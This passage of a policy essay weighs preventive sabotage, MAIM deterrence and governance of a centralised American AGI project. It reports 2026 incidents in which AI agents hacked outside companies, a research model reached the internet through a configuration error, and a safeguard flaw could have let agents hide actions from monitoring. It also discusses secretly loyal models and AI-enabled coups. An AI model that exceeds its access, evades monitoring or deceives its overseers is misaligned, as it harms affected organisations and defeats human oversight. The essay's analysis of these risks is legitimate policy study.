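A country that is losing a race can also try to stop the country ahead with a preventive attack, meant to keep a rival from gaining a future advantage. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, the political scientist Karl Mueller includes cyberattacks, sabotage, assassination and threats among the possible methods. The targets could be data centres, chip factories, power lines, the models or the researchers.

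### The logic of attacking early

States usually prefer a bargain to a war, because fighting destroys things both sides want. In a 1995 article, James Fearon explained why bargaining can fail when power is shifting. The rising state would like to offer its rival concessions to avoid a war, but it can't credibly promise to keep making them once it is much stronger.

Suppose the United States and China divide 10 points of influence each year for ten years, and the winner of a war would take all the remaining points. China has a 50% chance of winning today and would lose 15 points by fighting, so it expects a net 35 points from a war now. If an American AI project will cut China's chance to 5% within a year, a war next year would be worth less than nothing to China, and Washington could then keep the remaining 90 points. The most Washington can credibly offer for peace is this year's 10 points,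 so China does better by attacking now.

If China's chance of winning falls by only 5 percentage points a year, a war next year is still worth 25.5 points to China. Washington can keep the peace by conceding 9.5 points this year and smaller amounts later. A binding promise of 10 points now and 3 a year afterwards would also prevent war in the fast case, since it adds up to 37 points. But nobody could enforce that promise after Washington had built superintelligence.

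The loss of power therefore has to be large and fast to make an attack attractive. It also has to be hard to reverse, because a state that expects to catch up in two years will have something to bargain with again. And war must not do too much damage. If fighting did 45 points of damage to China, China would expect only 5 from a war and would accept the 10. A nuclear war would do far more damage, which is a strong reason to expect sabotage before open war.

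Governments often hold back even when they fear a shift in power. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) note in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not do so, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. Japan's leaders, by contrast, went to war in 1941, and Mueller cites their disastrous war as an example of what strategic desperation can lead to.

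### What a declared project changes

As a rough calculation, a rival can expect to gain from sabotaging an AI project if q × r × L is greater than C. Here q is the chance that the project would cause the rival a terrible loss if nobody interfered, L is the size of that loss, and r is the proportion of the danger that the attack would remove. C is what the rival expects to lose by attacking, including through retaliation.

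Chinese leaders may have several reasons to put q low at present. Mueller suggests that they might be content to follow quickly and make better use of the technology, and might doubt whether Washington could control an AGI built by a private laboratory. Rendall and colleagues add that policymakers tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which makes preventive war less likely.

A declared national project would weaken all of these reasons. A president who merged the country's leading companies to build AGI would clearly not regard it as science fiction, and the government would control the result. Rivals would also find it harder to follow, because a secret project would offer no public models to copy. If Washington also announced that it wanted dominance, L would rise along with q.

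The merger might also put most of the chips and the best researchers at one site. This would raise r, because someone who wanted to slow American AI would no longer have to disrupt several companies at once.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that L is 100 and C is 10. If several companies are working without a declared aim, China might put q at 5% and r at 20%, so an attack would gain it only 1 point (q × r × L), which is less than C. If a national project raises q to 30% and r to 60%, an attack would gain 18 points, which is more than C. Washington could respond by hardening the site, which lowers r, or by threatening retaliation, which raises C.

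Stalin reacted mainly to the finished bomb, but a state considering a preventive attack can't wait that long, so it has to judge by signals such as mergers, budgets and speeches. American officials could explain that the project was defensive, but Mueller warns that a country's reputation changes slowly and that foreign governments trust actions over words. He also recommends that a leading country avoid overselling what AGI could do for its armed forces, which would be hard to do while asking Congress for trillions of dollars to build it.

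### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In a strategy published in March 2025, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang predict that states will sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, in which neither side dares to start a nuclear war because the other could still retaliate. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then running the data company Scale AI.

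Hendrycks and colleagues argue that one country's superintelligence project endangers all other states. If the project succeeds, its owner could dominate them. If its builders lose control of the AI, other states could be destroyed along with them. A rival therefore has a motive for sabotage whether it expects the project to succeed or fail. Hendrycks and colleagues also assume that the rival can detect the project and that sabotage is relatively easy. Since everyone knows this, no government should dare to make an open bid for dominance.

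A state might begin by spying on a rival's AI project and secretly degrading its training runs, which could look like an ordinary technical failure. It could then move on to open cyberattacks and, if those failed, to physical attacks on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to communicate this escalation ladder clearly, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see what is happening inside them. They think the AI powers are already in a state of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), but that keeping it stable will take care.

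Time's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a short version of the case, reverses the usual positions. It describes a scenario in which Beijing is ahead of the American laboratories and on the brink of recursive self-improvement, and discusses how Washington might reasonably respond. Americans who would want their government to sabotage that project should expect Chinese leaders to think the same way about an American one.

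"Superintelligence Strategy" objects to an American Manhattan Project for AI mainly because it could provoke sabotage or war. The paper describes the government using the Defense Production Act to send chips to a desert compound, where many of the top researchers would necessarily be Chinese citizens. Satellites could easily see the compound and missiles could easily hit it. Hendrycks and colleagues don't believe China would wait quietly to find out whether the United States was about to dominate it or lose control of a dangerous AI. In their chart of possible outcomes, one path ends in escalation even though the project outpaces China, avoids sabotage and keeps control of its AI.

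They also reject leaving developers alone, and they consider a voluntary moratorium unrealistic because armed forces want the capabilities it would ban. They would combine deterrence with efforts to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and to strengthen domestic industries such as chip manufacturing. The United States would still compete, but it would stop trying to win outright.

### Would the threat of sabotage work?

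#### Seeing a rival's progress

To deter a rival's AI project, a state must be able to detect it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. Satellites can photograph a data centre, and analysts can estimate its electricity use. But as the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage points out in the RAND collection, it is harder to tell who controls a cluster, what it is computing and how good the training methods are. Satellite images would not show, for example, that a project had secretly halved the compute it needed.

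Even good intelligence would produce many false alarms if dangerous breakthroughs were rare. Suppose there is a 5% chance in a given year that a rival is close to one, and that spies detect 80% of real cases but also raise the alarm in 10% of the years when no breakthrough is near. Only about 30% of alarms would then be real. A government that attacked at every alarm would usually be wrong, while one that waited for confirmation might act too late.

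Centralisation would probably make it harder for rivals to judge a country's AI progress. In a RAND collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe expect AI breakthroughs to stay fairly visible because private companies lead the work and have economic reasons to publicise it. A state project could end that publicity. Rivals would find its buildings more easily than those of several companies, but would know less about the work inside them.

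#### Agreeing on a threshold

Mutual assured destruction has a clear trigger, because nobody could mistake a nuclear attack on a city for ordinary research. Under MAIM, governments have to decide which research goes too far. Hendrycks and colleagues are most worried about fully autonomous AI research, which they distinguish from today's AI-assisted research. They imagine 10,000 copies of a system that works 100 times as fast as a human researcher. Even if overall progress became only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would take a year.

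Laboratories are likely to reach autonomous research gradually. OpenAI's agents already work more hours than its researchers, who still do almost all the high-level planning. If the agents' share of the work keeps rising, no single day will mark the transition. Hendrycks and colleagues list defining thresholds among the problems with no neat technical solution.

Mueller observes that an explicit red line also has a drawback, because a rival can safely go right up to it, whereas a vaguer threat might have kept the rival further away. But a project's leaders can more easily cross a vague line without realising it. David Abecassis, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, wants to change MAIM so that it meets the conditions for deterrence. He wrote his critique for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns about superintelligence.

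#### Doing lasting damage

Earlier attacks on nuclear programmes mostly delayed them. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Iraq then built a larger, secret weapons programme. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2009, but Iran soon replaced them and added more.

AI may be easier to rebuild in some ways. A laboratory can keep copies of its model weights in several places, and a cyberattack that ruins a training run leaves the researchers and their methods untouched. Chips are harder to replace, but American companies own millions that are used for other work. Rendall and colleagues doubt that a state could eliminate a rival's AI programme, and think it unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough.

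Repeated sabotage might still slow a project if each attack required few resources. Stopping a project for two months is useful to a rival that can do it again every two months. But the attacker would have to keep finding new weaknesses while the project's staff learned from each attack.

#### Avoiding escalation

Deterrence also requires the project's owner to fear what comes next without either side sliding into war. Mueller notes that a state losing the race might be quite willing to trade its own rook for its opponent's queen. If China were behind and expected to lose, it would gain from an exchange that destroyed both countries' projects, so an American threat to respond in kind would not deter it. A threat to do something worse might not be credible. Mueller refers readers to a RAND commentary on MAIM that he wrote with Iskander Rehman and Michael Mazarr.

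The likely response depends on the attack. It is practically impossible to bomb an American data centre anonymously, since few countries could do it and American sensors would detect the attack. A cyberattack or a bribed engineer would be much harder to trace. Mueller thinks some attacks are certainly too small or ambiguous to provoke a nuclear response, but nobody knows exactly where that limit lies, possibly not even the government that would have to respond.

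Rendall and colleagues doubt that China or the United States would go to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looked harmless, and they cite Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney's critique, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, in support. Their doubt is reasonable while AI progress looks like a series of product launches. Rendall and colleagues think the case for doubt would weaken if an intelligence explosion were clearly under way, because leaders might then accept a risk of nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis.

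MAIM seems more convincing as a warning that rivals may sabotage a project than as a promise of stability. A rival may attempt sabotage even with imperfect intelligence and no prospect of lasting results, if it expects a small gain and would lose very little by trying. Mueller argues the same about defence in general, noting that even a tiny chance of success may justify an attack if the attacker would lose almost nothing by making it.

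### One site or many

A merged organisation doesn't have to put everything in one place, and the Manhattan Project didn't. But if a national project did concentrate its chips, a successful strike would delay it much longer. If compute grows fivefold a year and an attack destroys part of it, the pooling formula applied in reverse gives the number of months the project would need to regain its previous level of compute.

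| Share of the project's compute destroyed | Months lost |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1.7 |
| 50% | 5.2 |
| 80% | 12 |
| 95% | 22 |

A project that was ten months ahead and kept 80% of its chips at one site could fall two months behind after a single strike on that site. If its chips were divided equally among five sites, a strike on one would delay it by less than two months. These figures assume that new chips keep arriving as before. The delay would be shorter if the government took replacement chips from cloud companies, and longer if the attack also destroyed a power station or killed key researchers.

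Hardening a single site could make it as safe as a project dispersed over five. Suppose an attack on an ordinary site succeeds half the time. To delay the dispersed project by a year or more, a rival would have to destroy at least four of the five sites, and if it attacked all five it would have about a 19% chance of doing so. The single site would be just as safe if its defences stopped 81% of attacks instead of half. The government might achieve that against saboteurs and hackers, since it would have only one place to guard.

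The five sites have less of an advantage if they share weaknesses. Merged laboratories would probably run the same software, so a single flaw could let an attacker into all of them. Separate companies with different systems are harder to disable all at once. This is partly why Mueller thinks the size and diversity of the American industry already make it hard to attack effectively.

Spreading a project across many sites makes sabotage harder but theft easier, because a saboteur has to disable most of the sites, while a thief needs to break into only one that holds the model weights. A government would therefore want few sites if it worried mainly about Chinese spies, and many if it worried mainly about Chinese sabotage. It could compromise by spreading chips widely and keeping the most valuable weights in one or two places, but the sites without those weights couldn't continue training the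 best model.

Good security creates a further problem for MAIM, because it makes attacks rarer but the remaining ones more violent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, deterrence would depend entirely on threats of missile attack, which they consider dangerously unstable. Suppose a rival would accept losses of up to 10 points to attack a project, and would lose 2 points through sabotage or 30 through a missile strike. Hardening the site against sabotage then prevents the attack. But if the rival becomes frightened enough to accept losses of 40, it will use missiles.

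Deciding where to build data centres involves a similar choice. Hendrycks and colleagues would put them far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people and be less likely to start a war. Mueller mentions the opposite approach, placing likely targets near civilians to deter an attack by making escalation seem more likely. Remote sites would therefore make an attack less dangerous but more tempting.

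Some RAND researchers prefer resilience to threats of attack. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should build a resilient AI industry and find ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons, whoever is winning the race. Several competing laboratories already provide some of that resilience, which a merged project would lose and have to rebuild.

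### Would nuclear deterrence survive?

All of this matters less if a rival with superintelligence still couldn't disarm a nuclear power. In his chapter of the RAND collection, Fearon argues that it couldn't. To escape nuclear retaliation, a country would need either a first strike that destroyed nearly all the enemy's weapons or an almost perfect defence against those that survived. He thinks AGI is unlikely to provide either.

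A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stocks at almost the same time. If there were 300 targets and each attack had an independent 99% chance of success, the chance of destroying them all would be only 5%. Even with a 99.9% success rate, at least one target would have a 26% chance of surviving. Nobody could rehearse the whole attack under real conditions, so even an excellent AI would struggle to estimate how likely it was to work. The defender could also add decoys and move its weapons at random.

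A perfect missile defence would have a similar problem, because a state can deliver a nuclear bomb without a missile. It could smuggle small bombs into the enemy's country or hide them at sea. Fearon notes that concern about American missile defences seems to have contributed to Russia's development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo. He also mentions a suggestion that countries could move their submarines to large lakes, such as Superior or Baikal, if they worry that AI will find them in the ocean.

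If Fearon is right, coming second is much less frightening. The United States has a vastly larger economy and arsenal than North Korea, but still can't safely invade it. An American lead in AI might likewise bring great wealth and better conventional weapons without giving Washington control over Beijing. China would then have much less reason to attack a merged American project, and the United States would have less reason to pursue the merger.

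Fearon concedes that nuclear weapons might not protect a country if an AI could control the minds of its leaders or generals, though he considers this fanciful. He also accepts that countermeasures take time and that rearming can be dangerous. If one side suddenly became much better at finding submarines, the other might put more weapons on alert before it had built new ones, which would increase the danger in a crisis.

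Rendall and colleagues answer that leaders might be quick to fire in a crisis even if a disarming strike were impossible, because they would act on their fears. Secret hacking could add to the risk if a government entered a confrontation without knowing its own systems were compromised. But Fearon suggests that when both sides suspect their systems have been hacked, neither can be sure a complicated attack will work, so both may be more reluctant to start one.

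Rendall and colleagues also object to how Fearon treats superintelligence. He doubts that anyone can usefully define something that is, by hypothesis, beyond present understanding. They reply that a threat can be hard to imagine and still be likely. Viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, but biological warfare is a real danger. This is a fair answer to someone who rules out surprises, but it gives no reason to think any particular surprise is more likely. It also doesn't address Fearon's specific argument about how many things would have to go right in a first strike.

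Their strongest reply concerns loss of control. Rendall and colleagues describe three risks of racing: being overtaken, causing a war and losing control of the AI. Nuclear weapons help with the first, because an overtaken country can still deter an invasion, but they don't help against a superintelligence that has escaped its builders. Such an AI could copy itself across the internet, persuade people to help it or hack critical systems, and its builders' country would be no more able to recall it than anyone else. Fearon says he has no considered view on AI systems that threaten security by pursuing their own aims.

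Even a rival with a perfectly safe nuclear deterrent could therefore have a reason to sabotage a reckless project. In the 2023 survey of AI experts, 40% of researchers thought power-seeking AI, superintelligent or not, had at least an even chance of emerging by 2043. A Chinese leader who shared that fear might see sabotage as self-defence even if he was sure Washington had no hostile plans. A national project could ease this fear only by showing rivals how it controlled its AI, which would be difficult if it also tried to keep everything secret from them.

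### Would a faster race be safer?

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, argues in the same collection that the period before AGI is more dangerous than AGI itself, because states don't know what their rivals can do or where they would draw the line, and so assume the worst. She compares this period to the years from 1945 to 1962, when similar uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She proposes getting through it sooner.

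She expects AGI to be useful mainly for forecasting and planning. Leaders could simulate the effects of a blockade or sanctions before ordering them, and rival governments using similar tools might reach similar conclusions. She thinks most crises escalate because each side misreads the other, so better forecasts would make war less likely.

This could be an argument for a national project if pooling did speed up research. But Kreps's argument depends on governments being able to follow one another's progress through published test results, computing use and similar signs, which a national project would probably prevent. Fast progress in secret would shorten the uncertain period but make it more frightening while it lasted.

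In the bargaining example, Washington could keep the peace with annual concessions when China's chance of winning a war fell by 5 points a year, but no possible concession was enough when it fell by 45 points in one year. Getting to AGI faster is therefore safer only if both countries arrive at nearly the same time, or if arriving first gives little military power. Kreps seems to assume something like this, since she treats AGI as shared infrastructure and criticises the idea of a secret weapon for whoever gets there first.

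Brundage, in the same collection, thinks speed itself is dangerous. Nuclear rivals had years to develop ideas such as mutual assured destruction, set up talks and agree on confidence-building measures. He thinks AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months. A government that believed its deterrent was about to disappear might attack on incomplete information because it saw no time to collect more.

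### How fast each side must expect AI to improve

Supporters of a national project have to assume that AI will improve slowly at first and then very fast. Early progress must be slow enough for the project to organise and build its data centres without alarming anyone into attacking, and later progress must be too fast for rivals to respond. Even on Aschenbrenner's fast schedule, China would have about two years to notice the project, prepare and strike.

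Hendrycks and colleagues' argument works only if the dangerous stage lasts long enough for spies to detect it, leaders to decide and saboteurs to act. If it lasted only weeks, a rival would have to attack earlier, on weaker evidence. If it lasted ten years, a rival could build its own AI or wait for better evidence, so it would have little reason to risk a conflict.

Fearon's argument is compatible with rapid progress in software as long as factories, armies and weapons change more slowly, which would give states time to adapt their nuclear forces. Rendall and colleagues need to show only that an intelligence explosion is plausible enough, even if unlikely, for a frightened government to act on, and that people might be unable to control the result.

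The RAND collection's September 2025 forecasts of when AGI would arrive varied widely. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Mueller expected no AGI before the 2030s and thought major economies and armed forces would then take more than a few years to adopt it widely. Kreps put full AGI 15 to 30 years away.

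Mueller thinks the risk of an attack depends more on how fast leaders believe AI is progressing than on how fast it actually is. Washington could set up a national project expecting ten years of steady work, while Beijing expected the same project to leave China helpless in two. The Americans would then see no reason to offer reassurance until after China had decided to attack.

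## Who controls the project, and whether it would slow down

The best safety argument for a merger is that a national project that used its lead to slow down would alarm rivals less and be safer for everyone. In the Armstrong model, a longer lead lets the leading team take more precautions. But that team always wants to be as safe as its lead allows, while the people running a real project would answer to a president and a Congress who might want other things.

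### Why a project founded to win might not stop

Forethought thinks a pause would be most valuable between human-level AI and superintelligence, when AI first threatens human survival and safety research is most useful. A pause would also be most difficult then, because the project's models would be doing research by themselves and the advantage its leaders had promised Congress would be months away. Forethought thinks that if the US government had justified the merger as a way to beat China, stopping might be politically harder even with a longer lead.

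To pause the project for three months, its director would have to tell the president that nobody could yet control what the project had built. The president would then have to risk letting China catch up while he was in office. If China got ahead, everyone would know he had made the decision, but if the pause prevented a disaster, he would have no way to prove it.

Voters might support a president who paused a national project, though. Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), an opinion column, cites a September poll in which a majority of respondents, including Trump voters, favoured an immediate halt to superintelligence development. In another poll, 63% thought the technology could destroy humanity. But voters can only press for a pause if they know there is something to worry about, and they might not know if the project is secret.

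States have paused in the middle of a race before. In January 1967, a fire killed three astronauts during a test of the Apollo spacecraft, and NASA flew no crew for 20 months while it redesigned the capsule. It still met the president's deadline by landing on the Moon in 1969. The secret Soviet programme launched Soyuz 1 with a cosmonaut aboard three months after the fire, although every uncrewed test of the craft had gone wrong. The parachute failed, killing the cosmonaut, Vladimir Komarov, and the Soviet Union then stopped crewed flights for 18 months.

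Both governments slowed down only after somebody had died, although engineers in both programmes had warned of serious faults. That record is encouraging if the first bad accident with AI is small. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that losing control of an AI more powerful than its makers would be irreversible, so a project might not be able to correct its mistake.

Outside critics can sometimes warn of danger before an accident. In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer and a co-author of *Superintelligence Strategy*, wrote publicly that superintelligence was arriving and that people could lose control of self-improving AI. He urged the industry to stop assuming that superintelligence was inevitable. Representative Yassamin Ansari called the same day for a pause in advanced AI development, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. More than 1,300 employees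 of frontier labs had already signed an open letter asking the industry to "pace the frontier". But staff of a classified project would need permission to publish such warnings, and anyone who revealed a secret test result could go to prison.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI stopped training twice in 2026 and cancelled a release, although supporters of a merger often say that competing companies would lose too much by stopping. The trouble began in July, when more than a thousand of OpenAI's AI agents hacked outside companies, including Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models.

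*OpenAI detiene el entrenamiento de sus modelos de IA más avanzados* (Miranda, 2026) reported that OpenAI halted the training of its most advanced models for two weeks in August after finding security risks in Astra, its next model. In September one of its research models used a configuration error to reach the internet. OpenAI paused training again, cut off internet access and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before resuming training on 1 October, according to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026).

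OpenAI cancelled the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*. OpenAI released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, about seven weeks after that report.

So a company with close competitors can stop, at least briefly. This weakens the fifth premise of the case for centralising, that only a project without domestic rivals can take the time to be careful. But the two training pauses together lasted six weeks at most, and both followed a failure or a newly discovered risk. No company is known to have stopped for six months over a mere suspicion of a problem.

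Competition may help explain why the pauses were short. GPT-6.2 came out days before Anthropic's stock market debut, and OpenAI advertised that it beat Anthropic's best Fable model on a test of professional work, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI was also raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. A national project would have no investors to reassure and no domestic rival competing for its customers, so it could pause for longer if its leaders wanted to.

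A national project would also have fewer reasons to stop. After OpenAI's agents trespassed on other organisations' systems, the company told more than 100 of them about unauthorised activity. METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that study AI risk, reviewed OpenAI's internal safeguards and found several weaknesses, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood said publicly that they had not verified the fixes. A national project could give the same reviewers security clearances, but it would then decide what they could publish. If its agents broke into a foreign company's systems, it would have a strong reason not to disclose it.

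### What the winner does next

Even a project that reached AGI first and safely would need a plan for using its lead. Gwern asks supporters of a race to say what they would do in the year or so before China caught up. The United States could launch huge cyberattacks on Chinese AI programmes, or ask the United Nations to ban rival AGIs and approve air strikes on China. It could share its AGI with China or license it. Or it could do nothing and have a year of economic growth above 10%. At 10%, the American economy would end the year about 8% larger than at its usual growth rate, a welcome gain but far too small to give it dominance.

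Gwern doesn't accept "ask the AGI" as an answer if the only plans left are ones the government has already refused to carry out. He mentions the mathematician John von Neumann, who favoured bombing Moscow immediately. In theory this could have preserved American nuclear supremacy, but no president would have done it.

Few of the answers so far would satisfy him. Aschenbrenner would offer peaceful benefits to countries that give up their own projects, but China would have to accept that offer from a rival it feared, when it might expect to catch up soon anyway. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the project to plan for the end from the start. The plan would have to be non-violent, leave other countries their sovereignty and avoid provoking retaliation. These conditions are sensible, but nobody has yet written a plan that meets them. She admits that this may prove impossible, in which case she would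 put diplomacy ahead of using the advantage.

Another answer is that there is no brief moment of victory to plan for. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Chessen, a technology policy fellow at RAND, and Martell, the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, reject the idea of AGI as a "wonder weapon". They expect it to be a general-purpose technology that most benefits the country that applies it best across its economy. If they are right, the winner would just put AGI to use, but a lead of a few months would be worth much less, and so would a merger that produces one.

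The plan also limits how much of its lead the project can use for caution. If the project is ten months ahead and its plan requires six months of clear superiority, it can spend only four months on safety. Supporters who promise both a careful project and a decisive advantage may be counting the same months towards both.

### Rules that could make the project stop

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether to centralise, but proposes seven safety features meant to reduce the damage if a government does. They include limits on automated AI research and research on verification, but five bear most directly on who can stop the project.

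| Feature | Failure it guards against | Who could override it |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting triggers | Leaders hear of a dangerous ability too late | Leaders who ignore the reports or raise the thresholds |
| Pause protocols | An engineer sees danger but has no power to stop the training | The board, which decides whether to resume |
| Board with legal authority | Managers approve their own work | Congress, by changing the law, or a president who replaces the members |
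| Independent audit | Safeguards look good but don't work | A president who dismisses the auditor |
| Diplomacy division | The project races a rival that isn't racing, or has no plan for a crisis | The president, who directs foreign policy |

Technical teams would report at regular intervals, such as quarterly, whenever a model showed an ability on a prepared list, and each time effective compute grew by a set factor. Effective compute counts better methods as well as more chips. When Hastings-Woodhouse wrote, OpenAI's policy was to test its models again after each doubling, Anthropic's after a fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's after a sixfold one. If effective compute grows almost 13-fold a year, a doubling takes just over three months and a sixfold increase more than eight. If a project used only the sixfold trigger, most of a ten-month lead could pass between two reports.

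For urgent warnings, she suggests copying CRITIC, the system that carries critical intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time such messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. She would let staff who disagreed with their managers go to a panel outside their chain of command, and a colleague could speak for them to keep them anonymous. She would also extend whistleblower protection to anyone who reasonably believed that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. The current law for contractors requires a whistleblower to point to a "substantial and specific danger", which is difficult when experts disagree about the danger.

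Any member of the technical staff could stop a training run by telling one contact person. The project would keep that person away from the model, in case the model had learned to manipulate people. The staff member would then have to justify the pause, perhaps within the hour, and a longer pause would need more senior approval. Hastings-Woodhouse recognises that a saboteur could abuse this power. But if 1,000 people each had a 2% chance per year of calling a needless one-hour halt, the project would lose only about 20 hours of training a year.

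On paper, the president could also order a halt alone, but the project could restart only if the technical teams presented evidence to the board that continuing was safe and a supermajority of the board agreed.

The board would consist of civilian experts on AI risk. Congress would give it the power to refuse new training runs and new internal uses of a model, but the government would still decide strategy. Hastings-Woodhouse wants to avoid a repeat of 1945, when four physicists advised the committee on the atomic bomb but had no vote. Her proposal is partly based on the board that oversees safety at American nuclear weapons facilities. That board has up to five members, whom the Senate must confirm, and no more than three can belong to one party. The Department of Energy can reject its advice, however, so she would give the AI board binding powers more like those of the Nuclear Regulatory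 Commission.

Giving the AI board binding powers may not protect its members from dismissal. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, before his term ended. If a president could do the same to members of the AI board, he could replace those who voted against him. The supermajority requirement would slow him down. On a board of five that needed four votes to resume training, any two members could keep the project paused, so he would have to replace all but one of the objectors and get the Senate to confirm their replacements.

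The auditor would be in a similar position. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a special inspector general with enough technical knowledge to test whether the project's safeguards work. A separate team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each checkpoint but have no part in deciding how to respond. But in January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general at once. The law also lets the secretary of defense block some audits of secret military matters, as long as he tells Congress.

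The diplomacy division would track China's progress. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes keeping it strictly separate from the people building AGI, who might exaggerate that progress to justify going faster. The division would prepare detailed plans for a threat of war, a Chinese AGI, stolen model weights and an attempted coup by people inside the project. If the project had to stop because of an extreme danger, the United States would tell China, show it verifiable evidence if possible and try to negotiate a treaty, though a president could ignore all of these plans.

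These rules would be hardest to keep when they mattered most. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that nobody yet knows how to prove that models far more capable than today's are safe. A project that followed her rules would therefore probably have to pause, and she thinks its leaders should accept the delay. Congress would have to accept it too, after having funded a race, and a president who signed such a law would be agreeing in advance that the United States might stop before it won.

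### How one project concentrates power

A merger leaves no other domestic organisation with comparable AI. As Forethought notes, fewer outsiders then have the expertise and motive to expose misconduct.

The public would probably lose access to the best systems as well. Companies have to sell their newest models to keep up with each other, while a single project could keep its best models to itself. Townhall cites an estimate that frontier developers use less than 40% of their computing power to run models for users, and proposes raising this share to 75%. A secret project could cut it to zero, and people outside the project would then fall further behind those inside with each new model.

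The project would also be closer to the president. Forethought observes that he can follow one project much more closely than five. The project's leaders would gain access to other government resources, and the project and the government would become less independent of each other.

Davidson and Hadshar examine this danger further with Lukas Finnveden in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Someone who wants to seize power illegally usually needs the help of many soldiers and officials, who can refuse. If AI systems could do their work, a small group would no longer need them. The paper identifies several ways this could happen. A head of state could deploy military AI that obeyed him personally. Developers could give a model a secret loyalty, so that it appeared to serve everyone but would help one group seize power. Or a few people could keep the best AI for planning, hacking and weapons design to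 themselves.

A single project would make secret loyalties in AI models harder to find. Suppose, using invented figures, that five independent laboratories examine one another's models, and each has a 30% chance of noticing a hidden loyalty in a rival's model. The chance that at least one of the other four notices is 76%. A single team of inspectors with the same skill would have a 30% chance, and its managers might be the people who planted the loyalty. However, government inspectors with full access to the weights might do better than competitors who can only test the finished product.

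Private control is concentrated too, so Gibbons compares the heads of AI companies to a president who alone can order a nuclear strike. Some members of Congress have proposed limiting the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, and some other nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to agree to a launch. A national project could impose such a rule on AI more easily than five companies could. But if it gave the decision to the president alone, one person would hold both of the powers that worry Gibbons, over nuclear weapons and over AI.

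Forethought's best guess is that centralising is "probably net bad" because it would concentrate power. It holds this view loosely, but says readers shouldn't be very confident that centralising would be good. Its guess could be wrong if only a single project could be secure enough, if regulation failed to restrain the race between companies, if China responded less than expected, or if somebody designed a project with reliable limits on its own power. Forethought thinks that whether development is centralised matters less than how well it is done, and that either approach would depend heavily on a competent government.

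Whether a merger is worthwhile also depends on how likely AI is to escape human control. Forethought puts the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers didn't intend, below 10%, which is lower than many estimates. Suppose a merger would cut that chance by a quarter but add 3 percentage points to the risk of dictatorship, and that both outcomes are equally bad. If the initial chance is 8%, the merger removes 2 points of one risk and adds 3 of the other, so it does more harm than good. If the initial chance is 40%, the merger removes 10 points and is clearly worthwhile. Forethought doubts that a merger would reduce the risk from misaligned AI by much.

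### A project limited to basic training

Forethought suggests a way to get the safety benefits of a national project while giving it less power. The project would do only pre-training (the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data) and safety testing. It would have to share models close to its best with several private companies, which would adapt them and compete to sell access. Rules could also forbid the project to advertise, lobby or invest in the media.

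This would end the domestic race to train ever larger models, because only one organisation could train them. Customers could still choose between suppliers, and thousands of people outside the project would work with its models every day and might notice if something was wrong.

However, the limits apply mostly to what the project sells. It would still need AI systems to do the research for its next model, and those would be among the most capable in the country. If everyone else's systems were only "close" to the project's, its leaders would always have something better than anyone else. Giving several companies access would also give Chinese spies more targets.

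The most serious objection is that a government could withdraw the limits. A company that stopped sharing its models would lose customers, but the project would share its models only because a rule required it to. Forethought has seen no plan that seems nearly robust enough, and asks what would stop such a project from ignoring the rules once it became extremely powerful.

Some limits would be harder to reverse than others. The project could cut off online access in a minute, but it could not easily take back model weights that companies had already copied. Separately, Forethought proposes requiring any leading developer to sell the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best model, to keep it from dominating. At recent rates of progress, this would limit the developer's lead over domestic buyers to about 11 months. The government would then have to protect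 the weights at every company that bought them, losing part of the security benefit of having one project.

### Whether a rival would believe its promises

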